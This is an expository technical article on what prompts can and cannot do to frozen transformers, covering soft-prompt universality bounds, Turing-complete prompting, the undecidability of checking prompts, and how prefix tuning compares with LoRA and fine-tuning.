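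A longer prompt also needs larger vectors, because more stored points help only if the bandwidth shrinks, and a smaller bandwidth requires larger vectors. In the worked example, halving the bandwidth turns the vector $(12,-18,9)$ into $(48,-72,9)$. In general, the bound on vector length grows as $n^{2/(2a+d)}$. For a Lipschitz function on a curve, using eight times as many vectors halves the typical error, but the vectors may have to be four times as long.

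A wider layer can reduce this cost, since it has more coordinates over which to spread the same score. If the attention weights are random and the layer has width $w$, the bound on vector length grows as

$$\frac{n^{2/(2a+d)}}{\sqrt w}+1.$$

If the maps into and out of the layer are also random, the bound becomes $n^{2/(2a+d)}/w+\sqrt w$. Widening the layer then lowers the bound at first, but past some width the $\sqrt w$ term raises it.

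Hsu and Lai conclude that pretraining is "optional" for universality under soft prompts. Since a random transformer can have this property, it is not evidence that a model has learned anything. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* offers experimental support, reporting that soft prompts made randomly initialized transformers memorize finite datasets. In the universality theorems, whoever writes the prompt has to supply all the information about the function. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter into French supplies almost no French. The model learned French in training, and the theorems do not measure what training contributed.

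### From the theorems to models in use

The sufficient prompt lengths grow at very different rates as the allowed error shrinks. The last column gives the factor by which each length grows when the error is halved, for eight-dimensional inputs. The papers measure error in different ways, so the factors are only roughly comparable.

| Result | Functions | Model | Growth in prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
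| Wang and colleagues | Lipschitz, on sequences | Built; very deep | 256 |
| Petrov and colleagues | Continuous, on a sphere | One built attention head, with a prefix | $6\times10^{113}$ |
| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz, on sequences | Built; three layers, two of them extremely wide | 256 |
| Nakada and colleagues | With $s$ continuous derivatives | Small and built; ReLU attention | 16 for $s=1$, 4 for $s=2$ |
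| Hsu and Lai | Hölder, here with $a=1$ | One attention layer; random weights | 1,024 |

Even if halving the allowed error multiplies the prompt length by only 256, the prompt soon outgrows a context window. A prompt of length 100 grows to 1.7 billion vectors after three halvings. These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may exist, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

Petrov and colleagues consider their construction for sequences "highly unlikely" to arise in a model trained on real data. They suspect that prompts work in practice by changing how a model processes single tokens, while the attention patterns learned in training combine information across tokens. They suggest that a developer who wanted guaranteed universality for single tokens could build one suitable attention head into every layer. Wang and colleagues also prove that no prompt can make certain one-layer transformers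 memorize some simple datasets, so not every transformer is universal.

Hsu and Lai's theorem is closer to practice in one respect, because it holds for any weights that meet the condition on $M$, whether trained or random. But in large language models, each head's keys usually have far fewer dimensions than the embeddings, which caps the number of input dimensions for which the condition can hold.

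The proof also assumes a layer without normalization and uses prompt vectors that grow without bound. Many language models normalize vectors just before attention, so making a soft prompt's vectors longer would not narrow the bandwidth. The theorem is compatible with the limit that Bhargava and colleagues proved for a single attention layer because that limit assumes prompt vectors of bounded length.

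A user who can only type faces a further obstacle. Suppose the layer in the worked example had a vocabulary of just two tokens, with the vectors $(0,0,0)$ and $(12,-18,9)$. Leaving aside the input's attention to itself, a prompt with $A$ copies of the first token and $B$ copies of the second gives the output

$$\frac{9}{1+(A/B)\,e^{18-12x}}.$$

Every such prompt gives the same S-shaped curve from 0 to 9, shifted left or right. Shifting it by one unit takes about 163,000 copies of one token for each copy of the other, and no shift turns it into $x^2$. A real vocabulary has far more vectors, but the set is still fixed, and nobody chose it for storing tables.

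Petrov and colleagues point out that several text tokens could together encode one soft-prompt vector. If a prefix of $N$ vectors is enough, the number of text tokens grows in proportion to $mTN\log_V(1/\epsilon)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The transformer would have to decode the tokens back into vectors, and they leave open whether the result applies to real models. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues already covered prompting for discrete functions, although a 2025 survey of universality results, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, describes it as unexplored.

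## Can a text prompt make one transformer run any program?

A single transformer can run any program given in a text prompt if it is built for the purpose and can write as much intermediate text as the program needs. A soft prompt can make a frozen transformer approximate a function by storing some of the function's values, whereas a text prompt can hold a program that gives exact answers on inputs of any length.

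The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each state and each symbol under the head, a rule sets what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) includes a machine that swaps the 0s and 1s in a string using three rules. On a 0 it writes 1 and moves right, on a 1 it writes 0 and moves right, and on a blank it halts.

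According to the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's description from its tape and simulates it, so one fixed machine can run every program. Any system with this ability is called "Turing complete".

### A transformer built to execute its prompt

Earlier proofs built a separate transformer for each Turing machine. Qiu and colleagues built a single transformer $\Gamma$ and put the program in the prompt. The prompt $\pi_\varphi$ for a computable function $\varphi$ satisfies, for every input $x$ on which $\varphi$ is defined,

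$$\text{readout}\bigl(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi\cdot\text{tokenize}(x))\bigr)=\varphi(x).$$

The functions "tokenize" and "readout" only convert the input and output between formats. They run in time proportional to the length of what they convert, so they can't do the hard part of the computation.

The programs use two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0 (or a 1), or halt. Each input bit takes up two cells, a 1 followed by the bit itself, so that two 0s can stand for a blank. In this language, a program that inverts a string looks like this:

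| Number | Instruction for tape A | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell holds 0, jump to 8 | `A! ++++++++ @` |
| 1 | Move right | `AR` |
| 2 | If the cell holds 1, jump to 5 | `A? +++ @` |
| 3 | Write 1 | `A1` |
| 4 | If the cell holds 1, jump to 6 | `A? ++ @` |
| 5 | Write 0 | `A0` |
| 6 | Move right | `AR` |
| 7 | If the cell holds 1, jump to 1 | `A? ------ @` |
| 8 | Halt | `#` |

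A jump can cover any distance, but the vocabulary has only 23 tokens, so the prompt represents each jump as a string of plus or minus signs, one per instruction of distance. The whole prompt, including a marker at each end, has 34 tokens.

The transformer runs the program by writing down each step as it takes it. For the one-bit input 0, it writes an 11-token record of the steps, then the answer 1. The input is also given as a record of steps, the ones that would have written it on the tape.

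The transformer has no actual tape, so it has to work out the state of the tape from this record. The head's position is the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. Attention can only compute averages, which for a running total $S_i$ at place $i$ gives $S_i/(i+1)$. But it can also compute $1/(i+1)$, and normalizing the pair to length one removes the divisor:

$$u_i=\frac{(S_i,\,1)}{\sqrt{S_i^2+1}}.$$

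If the head was on the same cell at two places in the record, those places have the same vector, so their dot product is exactly 1. The dot product is smaller for different cells, which lets attention look up earlier visits to the current cell.

The difference can be tiny. The dot product is 0.99996 for cells 10 and 11, and for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about $5\times10^{-13}$ below 1. The arithmetic therefore needs more bits as the record grows, and their number grows as $\log(n+t)$ for an input of length $n$ and a program that takes $t$ steps.

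Such small differences also explain why Qiu and colleagues use "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score and splits it evenly between ties. They call this a realistic abstraction of softmax, but softmax would give cells 1,000 and 1,001 almost the same weight unless the scores were first multiplied by an enormous factor. Turing completeness does not require hardmax in general, since *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves the property for softmax.

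### How much text and memory a program needs

A two-tape Turing machine that takes $t$ steps needs a record whose length is proportional to $t$. With more tapes, the length grows at most as $t\log t$. This is efficient in theory, but the record keeps every step, so a program that takes a billion steps needs at least a billion tokens, even if it uses only a few tape cells.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) removes this requirement. Its transformer can also run any program loaded in the prompt, but with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision. The length of its context window has to match the memory the program uses, not its running time.

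That theorem is compatible with *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that no transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. The paper assumes that nothing about the transformer changes as the input grows, and rounding eventually gives different positions the same code. The earlier theorem allows a longer window for a larger computation.

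Qiao and colleagues also consider softmax transformers with exact arithmetic. If two inputs of length $n$ differ in one token before the last, the final scores of a transformer with $L$ layers differ by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the transformer. On long enough inputs, one token can therefore no longer change the answer by a fixed margin. For two layers, the bound falls by a factor of 500 between a thousand and a million tokens. But for 32 layers it keeps rising until $n$ reaches $e^{31}$, or about 29 trillion tokens, so it says little about deep models at the lengths people use.

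### Making a trained model follow a universal machine

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) claims that a base model, with its trained weights, can simulate any Turing machine, and cites the Turing completeness of transformers with unbounded resources. But that result only guarantees that suitable weights exist.

Schuurmans and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on every rule of a universal machine. They started from a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols and translated it into a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963. At each step, a Lag system reads the first two symbols of a string, adds what the matching rule specifies to the end, and deletes the first symbol. The translated machine has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules.

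The system prompt contained the full list of rules. The researchers added the left-hand side of each rule, a pair of symbols, and checked that the reply matched the right-hand side. Because decoding was greedy and all random seeds were fixed, the same pair always gets the same reply. The model's input is always the system prompt and one pair, so the 2,027 correct replies cover every possible run of the machine, however long.

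The string serves as the machine's memory and can be far longer than the context window. An outer loop passes the first two symbols to the model, appends the reply and moves on by one symbol. Most rules append one symbol, which keeps the string the same length, but 16 rules append two, which lets it grow. Without those 16 rules, the machine could never use more space than its input takes up, so it could not run every program. To allow two-symbol replies, "extended" decoding lets the model continue until it produces a stop token instead of cutting it off after one symbol.

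The method is extremely slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes 980,400. Each move is only one step of the small universal machine, which needs many steps to imitate one step of another program.

The model itself also does little, because it only has to find the right row in a table in the prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that extended decoding can simulate any Turing machine even with a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it.

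Google has withdrawn the Gemini model, so outsiders can no longer repeat the test. Lewandowski and colleagues redid it on a Llama 4 model with public weights. An automated search wrote the system prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback. They also tested untrained networks with random weights, including small attention networks. For these, they trained an encoder and a decoder to translate between the machine's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. With 64 dimensions, the networks followed all 1,857 rules from every random start. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but isn't the source of its computing power.

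### What happens over many steps

Models make mistakes in tests where they have to keep track of a whole computation themselves. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 tag systems, which are close relatives of Lag systems, and told them to write out up to 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 94% without an error. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that Lewandowski and colleagues proved universal, completed 19%. Its low score is compatible with the proof, because the proof relies on a specially optimized prompt and an outer loop that handles the memory.

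In ten longer runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made its first error between step 16 and step 683. Wu and colleagues say that such a model "inevitably fails" as the number of steps grows, but errors cannot occur if each step depends only on a short context and someone has checked every such context.

Lima and colleagues tested four models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 116 random Turing machines. The prompt explained how to carry out one transition, and the model then did one per turn until it made a mistake or the machine halted. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 transitions. From 60 transitions on, accuracy was below 25% even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four.

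Lima and colleagues describe this as predicting a correct transition only about a quarter of the time, which is misleading because they measure the share of runs with no error so far. If errors came at a constant rate, a 25% chance of completing 60 transitions without an error would mean getting each one right about 97.7% of the time. An error rate of 2.3% per step is low for a conversation, but it would make a long program very likely to fail.

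Models also did better with the full conversation than with only the instructions and the current tape, even though the next step depends only on the current tape. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier explanations help the model get the next step right.

### Can anyone check what a prompt will do?

An unrestricted prompt can make a universal system output any text $y$, because the prompt can be a program that prints $y$. When an operator fixes the first part of the prompt and users supply the rest, it is hard to determine whether any user input leads to $y$.

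With unlimited memory, no procedure can answer this for every operator prompt. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program $M$ ever stops on a given input $x$. No program can solve it in all cases, because one could then write a program that predicts its own behavior and does the opposite. Now take an operator prompt that encodes these instructions:

1. Ignore the user's input.
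2. Run $M$ on $x$ and discard the result.
3. Output $y$.

If $M$ halts on $x$, every user input leads to $y$, and otherwise none does. A checker that worked for all operator prompts would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about arbitrary AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem, which extends the result from one output to every nontrivial property of what a program computes. They propose building alignment into the architecture and requiring that models always halt.

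The question is still undecidable even if the program is guaranteed to halt. For example, the second instruction could tell the system to run $M$ for only as many steps as the user's input has tokens, and to output $y$ only if $M$ has halted by then. This program always halts, but some input leads to $y$ if and only if $M$ halts.

These theorems rule out a checker that works for every prompt, but many individual prompts are easy to check. The inverting program above, for instance, can output only a string of 0s and 1s the same length as its input.

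Real models have a fixed context window, which makes the question decidable. If generation stops when the window is full, a checker can run every input to the end. If old tokens drop out instead, the window can hold only finitely many texts, so under greedy decoding the model must eventually stop or repeat itself. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) reports a similar result for encoders, transformers that read an input once and accept or reject it. Whether an encoder accepts at least one input is undecidable in general, but decidable for inputs of bounded length.

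But decidable does not mean feasible. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of inputs of up to $N$ tokens is

$$V+V^2+\dots+V^N=\frac{V(V^N-1)}{V-1}.$$

With Qiu and colleagues' 23 tokens and a limit of ten tokens per input, there are about 43 trillion possible inputs. A computer that tested a million per second would need around 16 months to try them all. With a limit of 20 tokens, it would need 57 trillion years. Better methods can skip most inputs for some models, but the general search problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

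The context window is also no longer the relevant limit once a model can store text elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent made of fixed-precision transformers, an unlimited memory and simple tools is Turing complete. A real agent's storage is finite but can be far larger than its context window, so checking every possible window would miss behavior that depends on stored files.

### Running a program is not a disposition

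If a prompt contains a program that prints an insult, the transformer of Qiu and colleagues would print it, and so would any ordinary computer. The insult is therefore no evidence of the model's own tendencies. The mixture theorem, by contrast, is about a way of writing that the model already has and that the prompt only selects. One test for distinguishing the two cases is whether a different universal system would produce the same output from the same program. If it would, the behavior comes from the prompt.

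Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a failure to elicit a behavior "can, in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering". This holds for computations, given their outer loop. But as with soft prompts, the person writing the prompt may have to supply the knowledge, and someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison usually doesn't have it.

A program can also find answers its author doesn't know. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* notes that a transformer could run Levin's universal search, which tries all programs side by side and checks their answers. It solves any search problem as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, and the paper takes this to suggest "a form of general reasoning ability". But the constant factor can be enormous, because the search gives a 100-bit program only about one part in $2^{100}$ of the total running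 time. If the best algorithm is that long, the search takes about $10^{30}$ times as long as running it directly.

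## What can changing the weights do that a prompt cannot?

Changing a model's weights can reverse which of two input tokens an attention head attends to more. Petrov and colleagues proved in 2023 that no prompt can do this within a single layer. Their 2024 universality theorem is compatible with this limit, because a transformer built to look up answers in its prefix can do so without changing how it weighs the input tokens against each other.

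### A prefix takes attention but doesn't redirect it

A prefix adds terms to the denominator of every attention weight but does not change the other tokens' numerators. If the prefix receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention at some position, the weight on every other token there is multiplied by $1-\alpha$.

Suppose an attention head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. A prefix that takes 0.4 of the attention leaves them with 0.42 and 0.18, which is still a ratio of seven to three. No prefix of any length changes that ratio, but fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices and so reverse the weights to 0.3 and 0.7.

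By the same split that Bhargava and colleagues use, a prefix of one vector $s$ changes the head's output from $t$ to

$$t'=\alpha\,W_Vs+(1-\alpha)\,t.$$

The direction $W_Vs$ is the same for every input, and the input affects only how far the output moves towards it. With $n$ prefix vectors, the added part can vary within a space of at most $n$ dimensions. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes use little of this space, because the model spread its attention over the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input.

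The rule holds for each head separately, so a prefix can still change how much each head contributes relative to the others. Suppose one head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second head gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Added over both heads, the tokens get 0.9 and 1.1. A prefix that takes 0.9 of the first head's attention and almost none of the second's changes these totals to 0.27 and 0.83, even though the ratio between the two tokens' weights stays the same within each head. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already listed this head-by-head effect as an advantage of prefix tuning over adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model.

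### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to test what this means for learning. The tasks were sorting ten digits, adding one or two to each digit, and replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. One comparison used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix and adds a second one, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 update trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

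| Pretraining | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy with weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort; 1 layer, 1 head | Descending sort | 0% (1 vector) | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Two sorts, add one, add two; 1 layer, 4 heads | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| Same four tasks; 40 layers | Sort ascending, then add one | 93% (10 vectors) | Not reported |
| Same four tasks; 40 layers | Count occurrences | 1% (10 vectors) | Not reported |
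| Same four tasks; 4 layers | Count occurrences | 0% (12 vectors) | 92% (LoRA of rank 1) |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because the prefix and the LoRA update had the same number of trainable parameters. The results suggest that a prefix can select a skill or combine two skills, but can't supply a missing one. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* notes that fine-tuning can also change how a model updates its internal state as it reads, while a prompt has to work through the existing update mechanism.

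As with the failed searches for text prompts, the zeros don't prove that no suitable prefix exists. The theorem about ratios doesn't prove this either, because it limits only attention's output, and the small network after attention could in principle turn a shifted output into a quite different answer.

### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

For any one-layer transformer whose weights meet certain conditions, Wang and colleagues construct two examples and prove that no soft prompt of any length can make the transformer answer both correctly. The two inputs end in the same token but differ in the token before it, and each has its own required output at the last position.

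Since the last token is the same, its query is the same, and the average value vector $p$ that it reads from the prompt is the same too. Let $a_i$ be the attention output for example $i$ without a prompt. With the prompt it becomes

$$o_i=\lambda_ia_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,p,\qquad 0<\lambda_i<1.$$

If the layer's small network never maps two different vectors to the same output, each required answer calls for one particular $o_i$. In four dimensions, an impossible case looks like this:

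| | Without a prompt, $a_i$ | Required, $o_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Example 2 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

In example 1, the prompt has to cancel the 1 in the third coordinate, so the third coordinate of $p$ must be negative. In example 2, there is nothing to cancel, so the same coordinate must be zero, and no $p$ satisfies both conditions.

A prompt can't closely approximate the required outputs, either. In the first two coordinates, both outputs are multiples of the same pair of numbers, while the required outputs are perpendicular. The squared errors on the two examples therefore always add up to at least 1.

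Changing the weights solves the problem easily. Even without a prompt, the small network receives a different vector for each example, so training can teach it to produce the right answer for each one. In experiments with ten-dimensional tokens, Wang and colleagues found that lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning the small network reduced the error almost to zero. A LoRA update of rank 2 reduced it below $10^{-10}$.

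Wang and colleagues also compare how many parameters each method needs to memorize $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional tokens. A LoRA update needs at most a constant times $nd$ parameters. Some datasets require a prompt of at least $n$ vectors, or $nd$ parameters. The two bounds are of the same order, so they don't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters, although Wang and colleagues offer them as a partial explanation of LoRA's better results in practice.

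*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* extends the negative result to several attention heads and drops most of the conditions. It describes the outputs that prompts can reach for a pair of such inputs as "more or less a hyperplane", a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

The reachable set is so thin because a prompt controls fewer numbers than the outputs contain. When the inputs share a last token, the prompt affects the outputs only through the weighted sum of its value vectors and its total weight in each head. With $h$ heads of the usual size $d/h$, that gives $d+h$ adjustable numbers. BERT-base (2018) has $d=768$ and $h=12$, so a single layer of that size would have 780 adjustable numbers for two outputs with 1,536 coordinates in total. By this count, the reachable set has far fewer dimensions than a hyperplane. A third input with the same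 last token would add 768 output coordinates but no adjustable numbers.

### What depth adds

In a chatbot, the text before each reply usually ends with the same marker, so the last token is normally the same across messages. But only the first layer receives the same vector at that position. By the second layer, the vector there already contains information about the rest of the message, so different messages produce different queries.

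A prefix can also change the attention ratios one layer further up. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix, $\mu=W_Vs$ the direction that the prefix adds, and $H$ the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. If the prefix takes the same share $\alpha$ at every position, the second layer's score for position $j$, as seen from position $i$, is proportional to

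$$c_i+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu^\top Ht_j+(1-\alpha)^2\,t_i^\top Ht_j.$$

The constant $c_i$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The last term is the original score, scaled down. The middle term is new and raises the scores of some tokens relative to others. Suppose the original weights are again 0.7 and 0.3, with $\alpha=0.4$. The difference in original scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.31. If the middle term is larger by 1 for the second token, the weights become 0.33 and 0.67.

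The new preference is cruder than what fine-tuning can produce, because it favors the same tokens whichever position is attending. A change to $H$ can make the preference depend on both the attending position and the attended one. The small networks between real layers loosen this restriction further, but Petrov and colleagues give no theorem about how far. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also states that the fixed ratio holds only within one layer, because prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values above them.

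Measurements on trained models also show that prompting does more than shift internal vectors by a fixed amount. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or images under different instructions, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?". They then looked for a single map from the internal vectors under one instruction to those under the other. The two sets of vectors differed very little in early layers and more in deeper ones. Shifts and rotations explained much of the difference, but the map also had to mix dimensions to nearly recover the arrangement that the new task calls for. Adding one fixed vector can't do this.

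Fixed ratios may not be the main reason prefix tuning often falls short. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably changed language models' attention patterns but still performed badly. It points instead to the competition between prefix and input for attention. Suppose ten prefix vectors each have a weight of 5 before normalization, and each input token has a weight of 1. The prefix then gets a third of the attention when the input has 100 tokens, but only 0.5% when it has 10,000.

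Petrov and colleagues conclude from their results that if prompts can't create new harmful behavior, then successful prompt attacks show that alignment training has only masked the old behavior. This may well be right for many attacks, but it depends on the one-layer limit also holding for deep trained models, a question the paper leaves to future work.

### How much a prompt can store

Some limits hold at any depth. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* asks how many question-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce, when the answers are arbitrary. The argument is a count. Suppose all vectors have length at most $r$ and answers only have to be right to within $\varepsilon$. Let $L$ be the transformer's Lipschitz constant. Prompts that lie very close together then give nearly the same answers, and a prompt of $m_p$ vectors has only about $(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{dm_p}$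 settings that differ noticeably. For $k$ answers of $m$ vectors each, there are at least $(r/3\varepsilon)^{dmk}$ clearly different combinations. Prompts can reach only a small fraction of these once

$$k>\frac{m_p}{m}\cdot\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}.$$

With $r=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $L=100$ and answers of ten vectors, a prompt of 100 vectors reaches its limit at 29 pairs. Doubling the prompt length doubles the limit. Even a much more sensitive transformer, with $L=10^{30}$, raises the limit for a 100-vector prompt only to 213 pairs.

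This limit also applies to other methods with a fixed number of adjustable parameters of limited precision, including LoRA. They can store only so many arbitrary answers. Useful answers are rarely arbitrary, though, and a short prompt can draw on what the model learned in training.

The paper's other bound does apply to prompts in particular. It limits the number of pairs, however long the prompt is. Attention takes averages, so a very long prompt affects the output mainly through the proportions of different vectors in it. Once the prompt is long enough to set those proportions finely, adding more vectors changes almost nothing. The ceiling grows roughly as $(2Lr)^d$, which is about $10^{1767}$ for $L=100$, $r=1$ and $d=768$. That is too high for the theorem to explain trouble with contexts of a few hundred thousand tokens, although the paper presents it as the first formal proof of why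 models get worse with long contexts.

### When a prefix reaches further than a weight update

Prefixes can also have an advantage over weight updates. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) counts the new directions that each method can add to the value vectors of one attention layer for a given input. A LoRA update to the value matrix acts only through the input's own vectors. If these span $t$ dimensions and the update has rank $r$, it can add at most $\min(t,r)$ new directions. A prefix inserts its value vectors directly, so $m$ prefix vectors can add up to $m$ new directions. Neither method can add more directions than there are dimensions still unused.

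If the input's vectors all lie on one line, a LoRA update of any rank adds one new direction, while a prefix of two vectors adds two. If the input's vectors span 500 dimensions, a LoRA update of rank 64 adds up to 64 directions, while a prefix of 16 vectors adds only up to 16. Either method can therefore add more directions than the other, depending on the input, the LoRA rank and the prefix length.

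Counting directions does not capture what weight changes do best. A LoRA update to only the query and key matrices adds no new direction by this measure, but it can swap the attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The theorem also applies only to prefixes, not text prompts, and does not account for the small network after attention, which fine-tuning can change too.

Gupta and colleagues then trained prefixes for reasoning tasks and compared them with LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.9% with a prefix, higher than with either alternative. They reported a lead of about 11% over full fine-tuning. If that is a relative gain, it amounts to about eight questions, not much more than chance variation on a test of this size. The model's answers were also 34% shorter with the prefix than after full fine-tuning.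 On AIME, a mathematics competition, no method improved on the original model's score of about 13%, and the weight updates lowered it to about 10%.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are based on more data. With a Llama 2 model, the prefix reached 50% accuracy with 59% fewer training examples than LoRA, or with 46% fewer parameters. However, LoRA may not have performed as well as it could, because all methods used the same learning rate. On the other training set, Gupta and colleagues gave LoRA and prefixes a rate 100 times that of full fine-tuning.

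Worked examples in the prompt are the more relevant comparison for someone who can only type. On GSM8K, the prefix beat the best such prompt by 44.8 percentage points. Soft prompts at the input layer also brought only modest gains. The frozen weights were clearly capable of the better performance, but reaching it took vectors trained inside every layer.

### A prompt rewritten as a weight update

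Another line of work seems to erase the difference between prompting and changing weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can delete a context, change a weight matrix instead, and get exactly the same output. Let $a$ be the attention output for some token without the context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $W$ the first matrix of the small network that comes next. The update is

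$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a=\|a\|^2$, multiplying out gives $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa_C$, so the rest of the network receives the same input as it would with the context. The update has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. Layers with a residual connection also need an added vector.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every layer and token position. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. In that paper's tests, Gemma 3 models with updated weights and no prompt produced almost exactly the same probabilities as the original models with the prompt.

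But they computed a new update for every token, and each one had to absorb the prompt and everything generated so far. Fine-tuning has to make do with a single update for all inputs. A small example shows how much this matters. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and suppose the context turns the attention output $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$ for one token and $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$ for another. One update can handle both:

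$$W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix turns $(1,1)$ into $(2,3)$. If the context turns $(1,1)$ into anything else for a third token, no single update reproduces the context's effect on all three tokens.

A fixed update can still be a good approximation. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues fitted one to as many as 100 sample tokens. As the sample grew, the update's effect on new tokens also came close to that of the context. The updates implied by a series of examples also pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples. These results are evidence about one simple task, since the formula itself holds for every context and even for random weights.

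The formula turns any prompt into weight updates, one for each token, but it doesn't turn a given weight update into a prompt. In the two-example problem of Wang and colleagues, every soft prompt is equivalent to one weight update for the first example and another for the second. No prompt gets both examples right, but fine-tuning finds a single weight update that does.

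## Can a long context stand in for training?

A prompt can replace training when the target is a single task that pretraining covered, because the prompt then only has to identify the task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* derives this from an idealized account of pretraining. According to the paper, prompting may fail where fine-tuning can still work if the target is a mixture of several tasks or a task substantially unlike any in pretraining.

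This account uses the same many-component picture as Baker and colleagues, with tasks as the components. The ideal predictor averages over all the tasks, and a text prompt works by changing the probability it assigns to each one. If pretraining gave the target task positive probability, a long enough prompt of typical text from that task concentrates the probability on it.

Suppose again that the tasks are coins, and that each coin's bias (its probability of heads) was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The target coin has a bias of 0.2. After a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 21/102, or about 0.206.

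### Two coins that no string of flips can describe

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 toward heads, and keeps flipping it. A good predictor should start at even odds and shift quickly, since each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four. After ten heads those odds exceed a million to one, so the right probability for another head is 0.8. The unprompted model gives 11/12, or about 0.917, because it still allows for coins with biases above 0.8.

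A prompt of flips can't correct this. After $a$ heads and $b$ tails, the model's belief about the bias $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^a(1-\theta)^b.$$

The logarithm of this expression is $a\log\theta+b\log(1-\theta)$, which is concave, so the belief never has more than one peak. The right belief has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with no probability between them. A longer prompt only narrows the single peak.

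A balanced prompt does keep the first prediction at one half, but the later ones go wrong:

| Heads seen after the prompt | Right prediction | No prompt | Prompt of 2 heads, 2 tails | Prompt of 20 heads, 20 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.667 | 0.571 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.596 |

The wrong starting belief causes a modest but lasting loss. Compared with someone who knows which coin it is, the right predictor loses at most one bit in total, which is the information needed to identify one of two coins. The unprompted model loses, on average, a total of about 2.1 bits over 50 flips and 3.1 over 200, and the loss keeps growing.

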